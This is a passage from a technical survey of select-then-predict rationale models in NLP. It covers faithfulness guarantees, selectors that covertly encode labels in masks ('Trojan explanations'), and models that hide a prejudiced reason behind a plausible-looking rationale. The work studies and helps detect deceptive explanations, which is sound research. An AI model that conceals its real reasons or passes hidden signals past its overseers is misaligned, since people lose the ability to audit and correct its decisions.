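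The MultiRC result is also suspicious, because MultiRC questions are supposed to require several sentences. Glockner and colleagues sorted the test questions by how many of three single-sentence models answered them correctly. Full-text BERT had an F1 of 93.3 on the questions that all three got right and 11.8 on those that none got right. This suggests that full-text BERT, too, often relied on clues within single sentences instead of combining sentences. The selected sentences shared many words with the question and answer, which points to word overlap as one such clue.

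Isolating a sentence can also remove context needed to interpret it. For example, the network has no information about whom "he" refers to if the name is in the previous sentence. Glockner and colleagues therefore recommend always showing users the selected sentence in context.

### Predicting from the full text after all

Two later methods let the predictor read the full input and train the rationale to match the predictor's behaviour. This removes the guarantee that unselected words had no influence on the prediction, so faithfulness has to be measured.

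Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, train a classifier together with a network that scores tokens. The two networks are either separate or share an encoder. The loss is

L = L_task + α_c L_comp + α_s L_suff + α_p L_plaus.

L_task is the usual cross-entropy on the full text. With CE for cross-entropy and m for a margin, the sufficiency term is

L_suff = max(−m, CE(rationale) − CE(full text)) + m.

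UNIREX's sufficiency loss, L_suff, falls as the rationale alone becomes a better basis for predicting the correct label. L_comp falls as the text without the rationale becomes a worse one, and L_plaus compares the selector's token scores with human annotations. Gradients can't pass through the choice of top-scoring tokens, so when the selector and classifier are separate networks, the two faithfulness losses train only the classifier. In that case, UNIREX makes the rationale more faithful by changing the classifier to fit it.

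On SST, the version with separate networks reached 93.8% accuracy, the same as an ordinary classifier explained by integrated gradients, which add up a token's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.12 to 0.32, and sufficiency improved from 0.26 to 0.17. Chan and colleagues report only 78.8% accuracy for FRESH, but they used integrated-gradient scores, which work poorly with it. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) reports that FRESH got an F1 of 76.8 on SST with those scores and 87.7 with scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. Much of FRESH's apparent loss of accuracy therefore comes from the choice of score.

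The rationalized transformer predictor (RTP), which Brinner and Zarrieß introduced in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, uses a single network. One pass over the text produces the label and a separate soft mask for each class. The network learns to classify from unaltered texts. To train the mask m for the correct class, the program blends each token's vector x with an uninformative vector b,

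x_kept = m·x + (1 − m)·b, x_removed = (1 − m)·x + m·b,

and runs the same network on both results. The mask improves if the kept text supports the correct class and the removed text does not. These second passes update the mask but do not train the classifier on altered text, so the classifier cannot adapt to a code in the rationales. To produce longer phrases, each token's score also raises or lowers the mask values of its neighbours.

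Brinner and Zarrieß compared RTP with other methods on film reviews and on invasive-species abstracts labelled by the hypotheses they address. They measured overlap with human annotations using token-level F1.

| Data | Method | Classification F1 | Overlap | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LIME on a standard classifier | 0.965 | 0.369 | 0.005 | 0.603 |
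| Film reviews | 2016 design | 0.930 | 0.508 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| Film reviews | RTP | 0.975 | 0.527 | −0.006 | 0.803 |
| Abstracts | LIME on a standard classifier | 0.748 | 0.273 | 0.039 | 0.357 |
| Abstracts | 2016 design | 0.675 | 0.270 | −0.050 | 0.303 |
| Abstracts | RTP | 0.710 | 0.415 | 0.066 | 0.565 |

RTP has a large lead in comprehensiveness partly because its training loss penalizes evidence left outside the mask, which the 2016 loss does not do. Its sufficiency scores are no better than those of the 2016 design. The overlap result on abstracts depends less on the training loss, and the separate masks help there because an abstract can address several hypotheses.

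### Text from other domains and later years

On unfamiliar text, the selector may miss the evidence, or the predictor may predict the wrong label from it. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained models on one kind of review and tested them on others without retraining. FRESH used BERT and HardKuma used a smaller recurrent network, so each has its own full-text baseline. The table gives macro F1 for the six train-test pairs among SST, IMDB and restaurant reviews from Yelp.

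| Trained on → tested on | Full-text BERT | FRESH, scaled attention | FRESH, plain attention | Full-text recurrent | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST → IMDB | 84.3 | 81.8 | 52.6 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| SST → Yelp | 87.9 | 88.1 | 72.6 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| IMDB → SST | 85.8 | 80.9 | 71.8 | 77.5 | 73.6 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 91.0 | 87.8 | 82.0 | 41.0 | 47.2 |
| Yelp → SST | 86.8 | 59.3 | 69.8 | 80.4 | 72.4 |
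| Yelp → IMDB | 88.6 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.5 | 73.3 |

With scaled attention, FRESH stayed within about 5 points of BERT except when trained on Yelp, where it lost up to 27. On six further pairs of Amazon product categories, it lost between 1 and 6 points. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that HardKuma learned too much restaurant-specific information from Yelp's very large training set, and the same may be true of FRESH. In one restaurant review, the Yelp model focused on "must taste", while models trained on film reviews focused on "amazing", a word useful in both domains.

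They conclude that both designs can be used on new domains, since the difference from the full-text baseline was not significant in 9 of 12 pairs for HardKuma and 5 for FRESH. But with only five runs per model, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence of equal performance. HardKuma also had a lower F1 than FRESH with scaled attention in 11 of the 12 pairs.

UNIREX shows that a model's rationales can score well on faithfulness even when its predictions are poor. Chan and colleagues applied a version trained on SST to hate speech detection, a task it had not been trained on. Its F1 was about 10%, but its comprehensiveness (0.17) and sufficiency (0.12) were both better than those of integrated gradients.

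*On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of time by training models on older texts and testing them on newer ones. On five of six datasets, the performance of FRESH with scaled attention largely tracked that of full-text BERT. The selected words changed with the data. In fact-checks, for example, "web" and "site" gave way to "video" and "social". HardKuma and SPECTRA still performed well on newer texts where they had matched their full-text baseline on older ones.

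The study also found that sufficiency did not predict which scores would work well in FRESH. On AGNews, rationales from DeepLift, which compares the network's activations with those for a blank input, were less sufficient than random words, yet a predictor trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the full text. Sufficiency measures how the original classifier responds to a fragment unlike anything in its training data, while FRESH trains a new predictor on such fragments. That predictor can learn from patterns the original classifier would not use, including traces of the selector's own decision.

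## What "faithful by construction" does and does not guarantee

The selector's decision can leave traces in the rationale because the guarantee of faithfulness covers only part of the model. Write s for the selector and p for the predictor. As Jacovi and Goldberg set it out in their paper on social attribution, the model's output for a text x is

p(s(x) ⊙ x).

The text appears twice in this formula. The predictor receives it through the mask, but the selector receives all of it. Suppose that m is one particular mask and that a second text, x′, differs from x only in words that m drops. Then m ⊙ x and m ⊙ x′ are identical, so

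p(m ⊙ x) = p(m ⊙ x′).

Faithfulness by construction guarantees only that changing the unselected words cannot change the prediction if the mask stays the same. This holds for any predictor, however complex, because identical inputs give identical outputs. But in use, the selector computes a new mask s(x) for every text x. If an edited text x′ gets a different mask, the predictor receives different words and its output can change.

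Take an invented hotel review of two sentences and a selector that keeps one of them.

| Review | Mask | Kept sentence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The staff were kind. The room was dirty." | Computed by the selector | "The room was dirty." | Negative |
| "The staff were wonderful. The room was dirty." | Held fixed | "The room was dirty." | Negative |
| "The staff were wonderful. The room was dirty." | Computed again | "The staff were wonderful." | Positive |

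Replacing the word "kind" reversed the prediction, even though the word was not in the original rationale. A reader can conclude from the first row that the staff made no difference to the predictor, but not that they made no difference to the whole model.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a small rule-based model that can leave a decisive word out of its rationale. If a text contains "very good", the model selects only "very" and outputs a sentiment score of 1. If it contains "not good", the model selects "not" and outputs −0.8. If it contains "good" but neither of those phrases, the model selects "good" and outputs 0.8. Otherwise it selects nothing and outputs 0. For "The movie is very good", the rationale is "very", even though deleting "good" would lower the score from 1 to 0.

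Camburu proposes running the whole model again on the rationale alone to check whether the output stays the same. In this example, "very" alone gives 0 instead of 1, so the rationale fails. The check needs only one more run per text.

The guarantee also does not cover which of the kept words the predictor used. Camburu describes a model that has learned to treat the word "bottle" as a sign of a positive review. If its rationales also include real praise, the praise hides the model's reliance on "bottle". Checking whether a smaller part of the rationale would have been enough may require testing every subset, and a ten-word rationale has 1,024 of them.

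### What the predictor must not receive

Even the narrow guarantee holds only if the program masks words before any network mixes information between them. If a transformer has already processed the whole review, the vector for "dirty" could carry information about "kind" to the predictor even after the program masks "kind". Bastings and colleagues avoid this by looking up each word's vector afresh and multiplying it by its mask entry before running the predictor's recurrent network. Dai and Goebel mask the token vectors before the predictor's transformer layers.

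Sharing weights, as FR does, doesn't break the guarantee, because the shared network processes the rationale from scratch. PLMR splits one transformer into selecting and predicting layers, and it would lose the guarantee if the predicting layers took the selecting layers' vectors as input.

Masking a word in this way still reveals its position. In Bastings and colleagues' model, the recurrent network still takes a step at each dropped word, with a vector of zeros as input. After masking, Dai and Goebel add the vectors that encode position, so a dropped token still has a place in the sequence. Replacing each dropped word with a special mask token would show the gaps even more clearly. FRESH passes on the snippet as a separate text, without the original positions, but it keeps a fixed share of each text, so the snippet's length roughly indicates the length of the original.

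The exact guarantee is therefore that the prediction depends on the text only through the kept words and the mask, which is the pattern of what the selector kept and dropped. The selector computes the mask from the whole text, so the mask can carry information about words the predictor never receives. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for a rationale that carries the label in ways a reader would not expect.

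### How the claim grew

Lei and colleagues made a more modest claim in 2016, when they introduced rationales as "justifications" that had to be short and sufficient for the prediction. By 2019, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* described the approach as a common way to "ensure that predictive models reveal how they use any available features". But the first-word or last-word code in the same paper is short and sufficient, as the 2016 criteria require, and still doesn't explain the prediction.

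Jain and colleagues introduced the phrase "by construction" a year later, with a qualification that later papers often omit. They say FRESH's rationales are faithful with respect to its final classifier, the predictor. They also concede that they do not clearly understand how the predictor uses the words it receives.

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* argued in 2023 that certification of exclusion, a guarantee named in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, ensures faithfulness, so researchers can "focus solely on plausibility". The 2023 paper also prints the example in which only a hyphen was kept from the review about stale cereal grains. It treats this as a spurious correlation between the mask and the label, to be removed by better training. That diagnosis is reasonable, but it undermines the claim that researchers can set faithfulness aside. The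 predictor did receive only the hyphen, yet the hyphen gives a false account of why the model called the review negative. The explanation is therefore unfaithful to the model as a whole, and this failure is visible only because a hyphen is also implausible.

Dai and Goebel (2026) describe the selected features as "actually the features used for the prediction". This is too strong, because the predictor may not use all of the selected features, and the selector may have used features it did not select to make its choice.

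### The dominant selector

Whether the difference between predictor and model matters depends on what people do with a rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg consider three uses:

- **Dispute.** Someone affected by a decision can object that the model ignored an important passage, or that the passage it kept does not justify the outcome.
- **Debug.** A developer can tell whether an error came from selecting the wrong words or from misjudging the right ones, which call for different repairs.
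- **Advice.** A user who does not know the right answer can decide how far to trust the model by checking whether its rationale looks sensible.

All three uses rely on the assumption that the selector gathers evidence and the predictor determines the label. A dominant selector violates this assumption because it has in effect determined the label before the predictor receives any input.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented film review that a model wrongly classifies as negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In the training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". But the selector has learned to imitate rationales marked by people, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It therefore classifies the review as negative because of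 "Iran" but selects "disappointed" as the rationale. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive.

The predictor learns to treat "disappointed" as a strong clue, although the word is a weak one on its own, because the selector keeps it mostly in negative reviews. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 reviews contain the word and 60 of them are negative. A predictor that always received the word could be right only 60% of the time. Now suppose that the selector, using the full text, correctly classifies 90% of the negative reviews and 90% of the positive ones, and keeps "disappointed" only when it classifies a review as negative. It then keeps the word in 54 negative reviews and 4 positive ones, so 93% of the reviews in which the predictor receives "disappointed" are negative.

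The rationale now fails in all three uses. The reviewer can say that the disappointment was only about the film's length, but can't object to the influence of "Iran" without knowing about it. A developer would try to change how the predictor handles the word "disappointed". A user looking for advice would see an understandable mistake instead of a prejudice. Camburu's check would probably not help either, because the model would likely predict "negative" again from "disappointed" alone.

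The example also shows why testing only for plausibility is risky. The selector leaves "Iran" out of the rationale because training rewards it for resembling human annotators. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility in explanations is an ethical issue, since it rewards a model for presenting an acceptable reason in place of the real one. They constructed the example by hand, so it shows that the guarantee permits this behaviour, but not how often it occurs in trained models.

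### What people read into a highlight

Their second example is a long review of a book holder, which praises its strength but complains about its price and loose clamps. Two imaginary models both predict "positive". One keeps only the word "nice", while the other keeps a range of good and bad points. Both rationales are equally faithful in the narrow sense, but the second seems much more useful because it looks like a summary that the predictor then based its judgement on. A reader can't tell from "nice" alone whether sturdiness played a part in the decision.

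Jacovi and Goldberg describe the difference using two terms from research on how people explain behaviour. Causal attribution identifies the chain of events that led to a result, while social attribution assigns an intention to whoever or whatever produced it. People readily make social attributions. In a 1944 experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers ascribed emotions and intentions to moving geometric shapes.

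It is causally accurate to say that a select-then-predict model selected certain words and then predicted a label from them. Readers also assume a purpose for the selection, usually one of two. They may take the highlight as a summary, made before any decision, of everything the decision needed, or as evidence picked to support a decision already made. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation method aligned if the model behaves the way readers assume, and they argue that a useful explanation has to be both faithful and aligned.

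They conclude that the select-then-predict design does not guarantee that a highlight is either a neutral summary of the text or evidence for the final decision. The selector learns from the same labels as the predictor, or from rationales chosen with those labels in mind, so nothing prevents it from predicting the label before it selects the highlight. The model can then end up predicting, selecting and predicting again. In that case, the highlight is not a neutral summary, and it isn't evidence for the final decision either, because the predictor made that decision without seeing the full text.

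This conclusion goes slightly too far about one of the assumptions, that the marked text is sufficient for the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg say the design cannot guarantee this, but the predictor does reach its decision from the marked text, so the assumption holds as long as "marked text" includes the positions of the marks. It fails if the words alone must be sufficient, which is what most readers would assume.

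A selector with no access to the task could serve as a true summarizer, because it would still read the whole text but could not choose words to suit a label. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote that no existing model had this property. It would probably make predictions less accurate, since a general summary of a beer review may leave out the smell.

### An opaque selector and a readable bottleneck

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, argue that the design offers no interpretability at all unless people understand the selector. Their counterexample has three parts:

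1. An ordinary classifier c′ reads the full text and predicts "positive" or "negative".
2. A selector s′ keeps the first word if c′ predicted "positive" and the first two words if it predicted "negative".
3. A predictor c learns to reproduce the output of c′ from the kept words.

The predictor c only has to count words, so the model is as accurate as c′. It also satisfies the guarantee, since c receives only the rationale. But c′ makes the actual decision, and it is as opaque as any other neural network.

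Nobody would accept "The" as an explanation, so Zheng and colleagues make the trick harder to spot. The new s′ keeps the three most positive words if c′ predicts "positive" and the three most negative if c′ predicts "negative", ranking words by their distance from fixed lists of positive and negative terms. An invented example is the review "Kind staff, lovely view and good food, but a dirty room, rude guests and terrible noise." If c′ predicts "negative", the rationale is "dirty", "rude", "terrible". If c′ predicts "positive", it is "kind", "lovely", "good". In both cases the predictor outputs the same label as c′ and the rationale looks convincing, but, as with FRESH's snippets, the rationale doesn't show how the model weighed the good points against the bad.

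In the last step, a single network s learns to imitate c′ and s′ together. The finished model is then a standard pair of selector and predictor, with nothing unusual in its structure. Zheng and colleagues add that an ordinary selector, if it is flexible enough, could learn the same behaviour without being taught it.

Requiring the rationale to be comprehensive would not rule this out. A selector could keep all the relevant evidence and the first one or two words of the text, and the predictor could use only those opening words. The leftover text would then contain no evidence, satisfying the penalty in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, and the rationale would look better than before.

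Zheng and colleagues compare a rationale to the last hidden layer of an image classifier. That layer also determines the output, and its values have some recognizable meaning, since similar images produce similar values. But researchers rarely offer these values as an explanation, because they do not understand the network that computes them. Zheng and colleagues argue that a rationale is the same kind of intermediate result and only seems more informative because it consists of words.

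The comparison is not quite fair to rationales. The values of an inner layer can depend on every pixel, so they exclude nothing. A rationale does guarantee that the predictor would give the same output for any text with the same kept words and the same mask. The counterexample doesn't refute this guarantee, but it shows that the guarantee can be nearly worthless, because in such a model the selector does all the interesting work before the predictor receives anything. The argument shows only that trained selectors could behave like this. The codes that emerge in joint training are evidence that some do. Zheng and colleagues' own experiments, which made harmless edits to sentences, mainly show that people find selectors hard to understand.

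### What the narrow claim is good for

Defenders of the design can still claim, as Jain and colleagues did, that the rationale is faithful with respect to the predictor, because none of these arguments refutes that. This faithfulness helps with one kind of debugging. If the kept words clearly support one label and the predictor outputs another, the predictor made a mistake.

The guarantee does not help detect whether a model exploits sensitive features such as gender, the problem that Jain and colleagues use to motivate faithful explanations. Suppose a model screens job applications and its rationales never include "he" or "she". The guarantee establishes that the predictor did not receive these words. But the selector did, and it could have used them to choose whether to keep an applicant's achievements or gaps in employment. To rule this out, an auditor would have to change the pronouns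 and rerun both the selector and the predictor, as with any opaque classifier.

The guarantee would cover the whole model if the mask did not depend on the content of the text, for example if a fixed rule always kept the first paragraph. Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence method is a partial step in this direction, but its poor results on film reviews show that such a step can reduce performance.

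### Predicting first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg's own solution is to reverse the order. In a model of the type they call predict-select-verify, the predictor first reads the full text and outputs a label, ŷ = p(x). The selector then looks for a highlight h that satisfies

p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ,

and the program verifies that it does. This suits the second of the two readings, in which the highlight is evidence for an earlier decision. The selector cannot influence the label, and accuracy does not suffer. That is a real advantage: in figures that Jacovi and Goldberg collected from eight datasets, using various networks, FRESH made up to 90% more errors than classifiers that read the full text.

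Many highlights usually pass the test, so Jacovi and Goldberg narrow the choice by asking why the model preferred one class to another. A user picks the alternative class and a highlight that makes the predictor choose it. The program then searches for the smallest addition to the highlight that restores the original prediction. In one of their examples, a model misclassified a business news item headlined "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit" as science and technology. Given only the body of the article, the model correctly predicted "business". Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline switched the prediction back to science and technology, so a developer can see where the error came from.

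Zheng and colleagues object that this procedure runs the predictor on texts with most words masked, which differ so much from normal texts that its output may be arbitrary. They also want selection to come before prediction, with a selector that people can understand, but they do not propose one. Jacovi and Goldberg had partly anticipated the problem with masked text by using BERT, which learns by filling in masked words, and by including randomly highlighted texts when they fine-tuned it. But training on random highlights is weak preparation for a search that tries highlights until the output changes, because the search is likely to find inputs that the model still handles oddly. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2018 experiment by Shi Feng and colleagues in which surprisingly small remnants of a text still produced the original prediction.

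A more basic limit is that a highlight can pass verification without being the reason for the decision. Suppose a predictor reads the whole review of the film about Iran and calls it negative because of "Iran". If it also outputs "negative" for "disappointed" alone, then "disappointed" passes verification, and the reader is as misled as before. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the highlight need not contain all the evidence. They guarantee only that it supports the decision. Because their method lets the predictor use unselected words, it has more in common with post-hoc explanation than with the 2016 design.

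### Explaining data or explaining a model

Another defence is that rationales were never mainly about the model. The selector learns from true labels, so Liu and colleagues call the approach "data-centric".

Dai and Goebel defend using rationales to explain data, by which they mean discovering which features of the training data are important for which predictions. They reject agreement with human annotators as an objective measure. In their example, a model predicts cancer from a radiology report and gives the name of the hospital as its rationale, where a doctor would have marked symptoms. They consider this a good rationale because it truthfully reflects what the model learned from biased data and shows people that they shouldn't rely on the prediction.

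How the selector arrived at a phrase matters less if the aim is to learn about the data. A phrase that goes with high ratings across many reviews is a real finding, even if an opaque network found it. But the selector can still affect how predictive a phrase appears. In the invented figures for "disappointed", the word predicts a negative review 93% of the time when the selector keeps it and 60% of the time overall. Only the 60% describes the data, because the 93% reflects the selector's behaviour. The maximum mutual information criterion does not separate the two, because the rationale Z = m ⊙ X includes the pattern of the mask as well as the words. To draw conclusions about the data, a researcher therefore has to measure how well a phrase predicts the label in all the texts that contain it, including those where the selector dropped it.

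The hospital example also assumes the point in dispute, since it works as a warning only if a selector that relies on the hospital name also keeps it. The guarantee would equally allow a selector to infer the diagnosis from the hospital name and pass on only a few symptoms.

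## How the choice of words can carry the label

A selector that keeps 10 tokens of a 100-token text can choose among about 1.7 × 10¹³ masks, so its choice can convey up to about 44 bits of information. A binary label needs only one bit, so the predictor could get the label from the mask and ignore the words.

The usual limits on rationales still allow such a code. A selector that must keep one unbroken block of ten tokens from a 100-token text can place it in 91 positions. That choice can carry about 6.5 bits, enough to identify any of 20 topics. FRESH hides the original positions from its predictor, which rules out codes based on position. But the selector still chooses which words the predictor receives, and that choice can also carry a label.

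### Why a code can be the cheapest rationale

Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training can favour a code for the label over real evidence. In their first lemma, a selector and a predictor are trained together with a penalty that rises with each selected feature, such as a word or a pixel. The lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than features, and that a special mask token replaces each dropped feature, so the predictor can tell which features were dropped. Under these conditions, the best possible pair selects at most one feature from any input.

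The proof constructs a code in which the mask identifies the class. The selector determines the class itself and keeps feature 1 for the first class, feature 2 for the second, and so on. The predictor checks which position is unmasked and outputs the matching class. With D features, D + 1 masks keep at most one feature, so every class can have its own mask. The predictions are perfect, so selecting more features could not improve them and would only raise the penalty.

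The one selected feature can be real evidence. If the word "undrinkable" is enough to determine a beer review's label, a selector that keeps only that word also satisfies the lemma. But when the real evidence takes several words, the selector can keep fewer words by using its choice of word as a code for the label.

Real labels are rarely certain, and a further lemma extends the argument to probabilities by letting each mask stand for a different level of confidence. A 100-token text has 101 masks that keep at most one token, enough to represent every whole percentage from 0 to 100 in a two-class task. Keeping up to two tokens allows 5,051 masks. The selector could therefore pass on a precise probability without the predictor using any of the words.

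These results describe the optimum, which gradient descent may not find, and they assume a selector that can classify the text by itself. The pressure to select a single feature also depends on a penalty for each feature selected. Many later models use a target length instead, so selecting fewer words than the target does not improve the training objective. This removes the code's advantage of needing fewer words, but the objective still does not favor evidence over a code that predicts equally well.

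### Ten digits from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues found a nearly pure code in L2X, the method that selects a fixed number of features. They trained it on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and tried selections of 1 to 200 pixels. They chose the smallest selection that kept accuracy within 5% of a classifier that saw the whole image, which scored 97.8%. One pixel was enough, giving 96.0% accuracy on 10,000 test images.

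No single pixel contains that much information about ten digits. A classifier trained on random sets of pixels got 11.4% right from the same selections, about what guessing would achieve. But the pixel can be in any of 784 locations. The selector recognized the digit and chose a location to match, and the predictor learned which digit each location indicated. Another jointly trained model in the study marked the digits 1 and 7 by selecting only a few pixels or none.

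This is strong evidence that a predictor can use a code, because the 96.0% is the accuracy of L2X's own predictor. But a code is easy to learn in this task because every image has the same size and the predictor has a separate input for each pixel. Texts vary in length, and the word at a given position changes from one text to the next.

### Evidence that depends on something unselected

A code can also work alongside real evidence. A control-flow feature is an input that determines which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin, measured in a blood test, indicates heart injury. If it is abnormal, a heart scan is the best predictor, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful.

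A selector can check the troponin value and keep only the scan that matches it. The predictor then doesn't need to see the blood test, because receiving a heart scan already implies that troponin was abnormal. A doctor reading the rationale sees the scan but not the troponin result that made it relevant.

The second lemma generalizes this case. Suppose the label comes from a decision tree in which control-flow features determine the branch, and each branch ends in a different set of features that determines the label's probabilities. One selector keeps the control-flow features and the final set, while a second keeps only the final set. Both allow equally good predictions because each final set is unique to its branch and therefore identifies it. The second selector incurs a smaller penalty, so the optimal selector omits the control-flow features. This result depends on the final sets being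 unique, because if two branches used the same features in different ways, the mask would not show which branch applied.

The developers of L2X and INVASE had tested both methods on artificial data of this kind. Each example has eleven random numbers, and the eleventh decides which group of the others determines the label. The eleventh number should therefore be in every rationale, but the lemma predicts that it would be in none. When Jethani and colleagues repeated the test on three such datasets, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. The researchers attribute these selections to incomplete training in INVASE and, in L2X, to a feature limit that sometimes left room for an extra feature.

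### Traces of the label in text rationales

For text, Jacovi and Goldberg describe three forms that their "Trojan explanations" can take:

- The mask alone gives the label, as in the first-word or last-word code.
- The kept tokens give the label through an arbitrary rule, as in the code of commas and full stops.
- The absence of evidence for every other class gives the label by default, as in GenSPP's empty rationales for posts without hate speech.

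It can be hard to tell from reading a rationale whether its words are evidence for the label or a code for it. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* shows a negative review that calls a beer's appearance "pretty gross" and complains of "no head, no lacing". From this review, a selector that had received a guessed label kept ". looks", "no" and "no". The two negations might be fragments of the complaint or just a mark for negative reviews. Liu and colleagues show a positive review whose whole rationale was a full stop, though they admit to cherry-picking the example.

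To look for codes systematically, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate recurrent classifier on masks alone, without any words, to predict the select-then-predict model's decision rather than the true label. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent. Elec contains reviews of electronics, and 20News contains newsgroup posts on 20 topics. Dashes mark results they did not report because training failed.

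| Dataset | Chance | 2016 design | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Elec | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| SST, two classes | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AGNews | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| 20News | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

Almost every result is above chance, though the 2016 design's result on Evidence Inference is not meaningfully above it. In a second experiment, the researchers gave a classifier only the length of the rationale, the number of capital letters and counts of characters such as commas, full stops, dashes and brackets. For comparison, they took the same counts from the full text.

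| Dataset | Counts from full text | 2016 design | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 51.2 | 57.8 | – | 52.5 |
| Elec | 56.4 | 60.4 | – | 57.7 |
| AGNews | 41.4 | 46.8 | 47.7 | 43.3 |
| 20News | 8.9 | – | 9.7 | 12.5 |

Selection made the decisions more predictable from these counts in every case, by about 1 to 7 points. Chance is too low a standard for the mask experiment. A mask has one entry per token, so it reveals the length of the text, and some of the above-chance results may come from that. On AGNews, length and punctuation in the full text already give 41.4%, the same as the masks of the 2016 design. The evidence for a code is clearest on IMDB, where the full-text counts are nearly useless but the masks of the 2016 design give 69.1%. The masks of FRESH give 54.2%, a much weaker sign of a code.

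### Available information and used information

These experiments show that masks contain information about the decision, but not that the predictor uses it, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. Suppose a selector keeps complaints and praise without encoding the label in its choice, and reviewers tend to put complaints at the end. The position of the kept words then predicts the decision, even if the predictor uses only the words themselves. Likewise, a selector that keeps company names in business news will pass on many capital letters without using them as a code. FRESH's predictor never receives most of the information in the mask.

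A low score would not rule out a code either. The separate classifier may fail to learn the code, or the code may lie in which words the selector keeps, which can't be seen from the mask alone. A direct test would be to keep the words the same, change the mask's pattern and check whether the prediction changes.

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing whether the predictor uses such signals. Alongside a model of the 2016 design, they trained an "attacker", a second selector that picks words from a review so that the model's own predictor gives the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative one. The attacks succeeded at a very high rate for all three beer aspects, so the predictor clearly responded to selections that did not match the true label. But some of these selections may have been meaningful.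 Many reviews contain both praise and criticism, so the attacker could have picked a genuine complaint from a positive review.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues provides weaker evidence, although its result seems more striking. They trained a predictor on randomly selected tenths of reviews, and it reached about 95% accuracy on smell. A predictor trained on full texts got only about 58% from the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first predictor had learned patterns unrelated to the label. However, the 95% accuracy was on the training reviews and did not carry over to new ones. Memorizing the training fragments would produce the same result, and a truly random choice of words carries no information about the label.

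### A definition based on probabilities

A word can predict the label much better when a selector has chosen it than it does in the data as a whole, as with "disappointed" in the earlier film-review example. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, use this kind of gap to define encoding.

Let v be a set of positions in the input, x_v the values at those positions, and E_v a variable that is 1 if the selector keeps exactly that set and 0 otherwise. A rationale is encoding if, for some selections and values that occur with positive probability, the label y still depends on E_v once x_v is known:

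P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

The left side is the probability of the label given the values and the fact that the selector chose them. The right side is the probability given only the values. If the two are equal for practically all rationales, the kept words contain everything the rationale reveals about the label.

Puli and colleagues illustrate this with three bits, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label y equals a with probability 0.9. If c is 0, y equals b with probability 0.9. The selector reads c, then keeps only a if c is 1 and only b if c is 0.

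Suppose a is 1. Half the time c is also 1, and y is then 1 with probability 0.9. The rest of the time y follows b, which is unknown, so y is 1 with probability 0.5. On average, y is 1 with probability 0.7. But if the selector kept a, c must be 1.

| What is known | Probability that y = 1 |
|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.7 |
| a = 1, and the selector kept a | 0.9 |
| a = 1, and the selector kept b | 0.5 |

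The increase from 0.7 to 0.9 comes entirely from the selection. Joint training rewards the predictor for using the selection, because answering 0.9 gives a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, while answering 0.7 gives 0.64 bits.

A selector that also kept c would not be encoding, because a reader could see why a or b mattered. But the predictor could still do no better than 0.9, so a penalty on each selected feature favours leaving c out, as Jethani's second lemma implies. A search for inputs that are informative on their own would not pick out c either, because y is 1 half the time whether c is 0 or 1.

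A selector is encoding exactly when two conditions both hold. The kept values must leave some doubt about whether the selector would choose those positions, and learning whether it would must change the probability of the label. A selector that always keeps the same positions fails the first condition. One that chooses positions by tossing a coin meets the first but fails the second, because the coin is unrelated to the label. Neither selector is encoding, even if its rationales are poor.

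Some evidence on the first condition comes from real text. Camburu trained models of the 2016 design on beer reviews and ran each selector again on only the words it had kept. The selection changed in 15.9% of reviews for appearance, 39.2% for palate and 72.0% for smell. This suggests the dropped words had often influenced the choice. But a selection counted as changed if even one word differed, and the selectors had not been trained on such fragments. The test also does not show whether the changes were related to the label.

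### Three kinds of encoding

Puli and colleagues show that their definition covers three kinds of encoding that earlier work had described only informally.

In position-based encoding, the location of the kept input indicates the label, whatever the input's value. For instance, a selector might keep a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. The first-word or last-word code is another example.

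In prediction-based encoding, the selector predicts the label from the whole text and keeps words that indicate the same label on their own. Given "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", it keeps "terrible" because that word is a stronger sign of a bad review than "not great", even though it describes the day.

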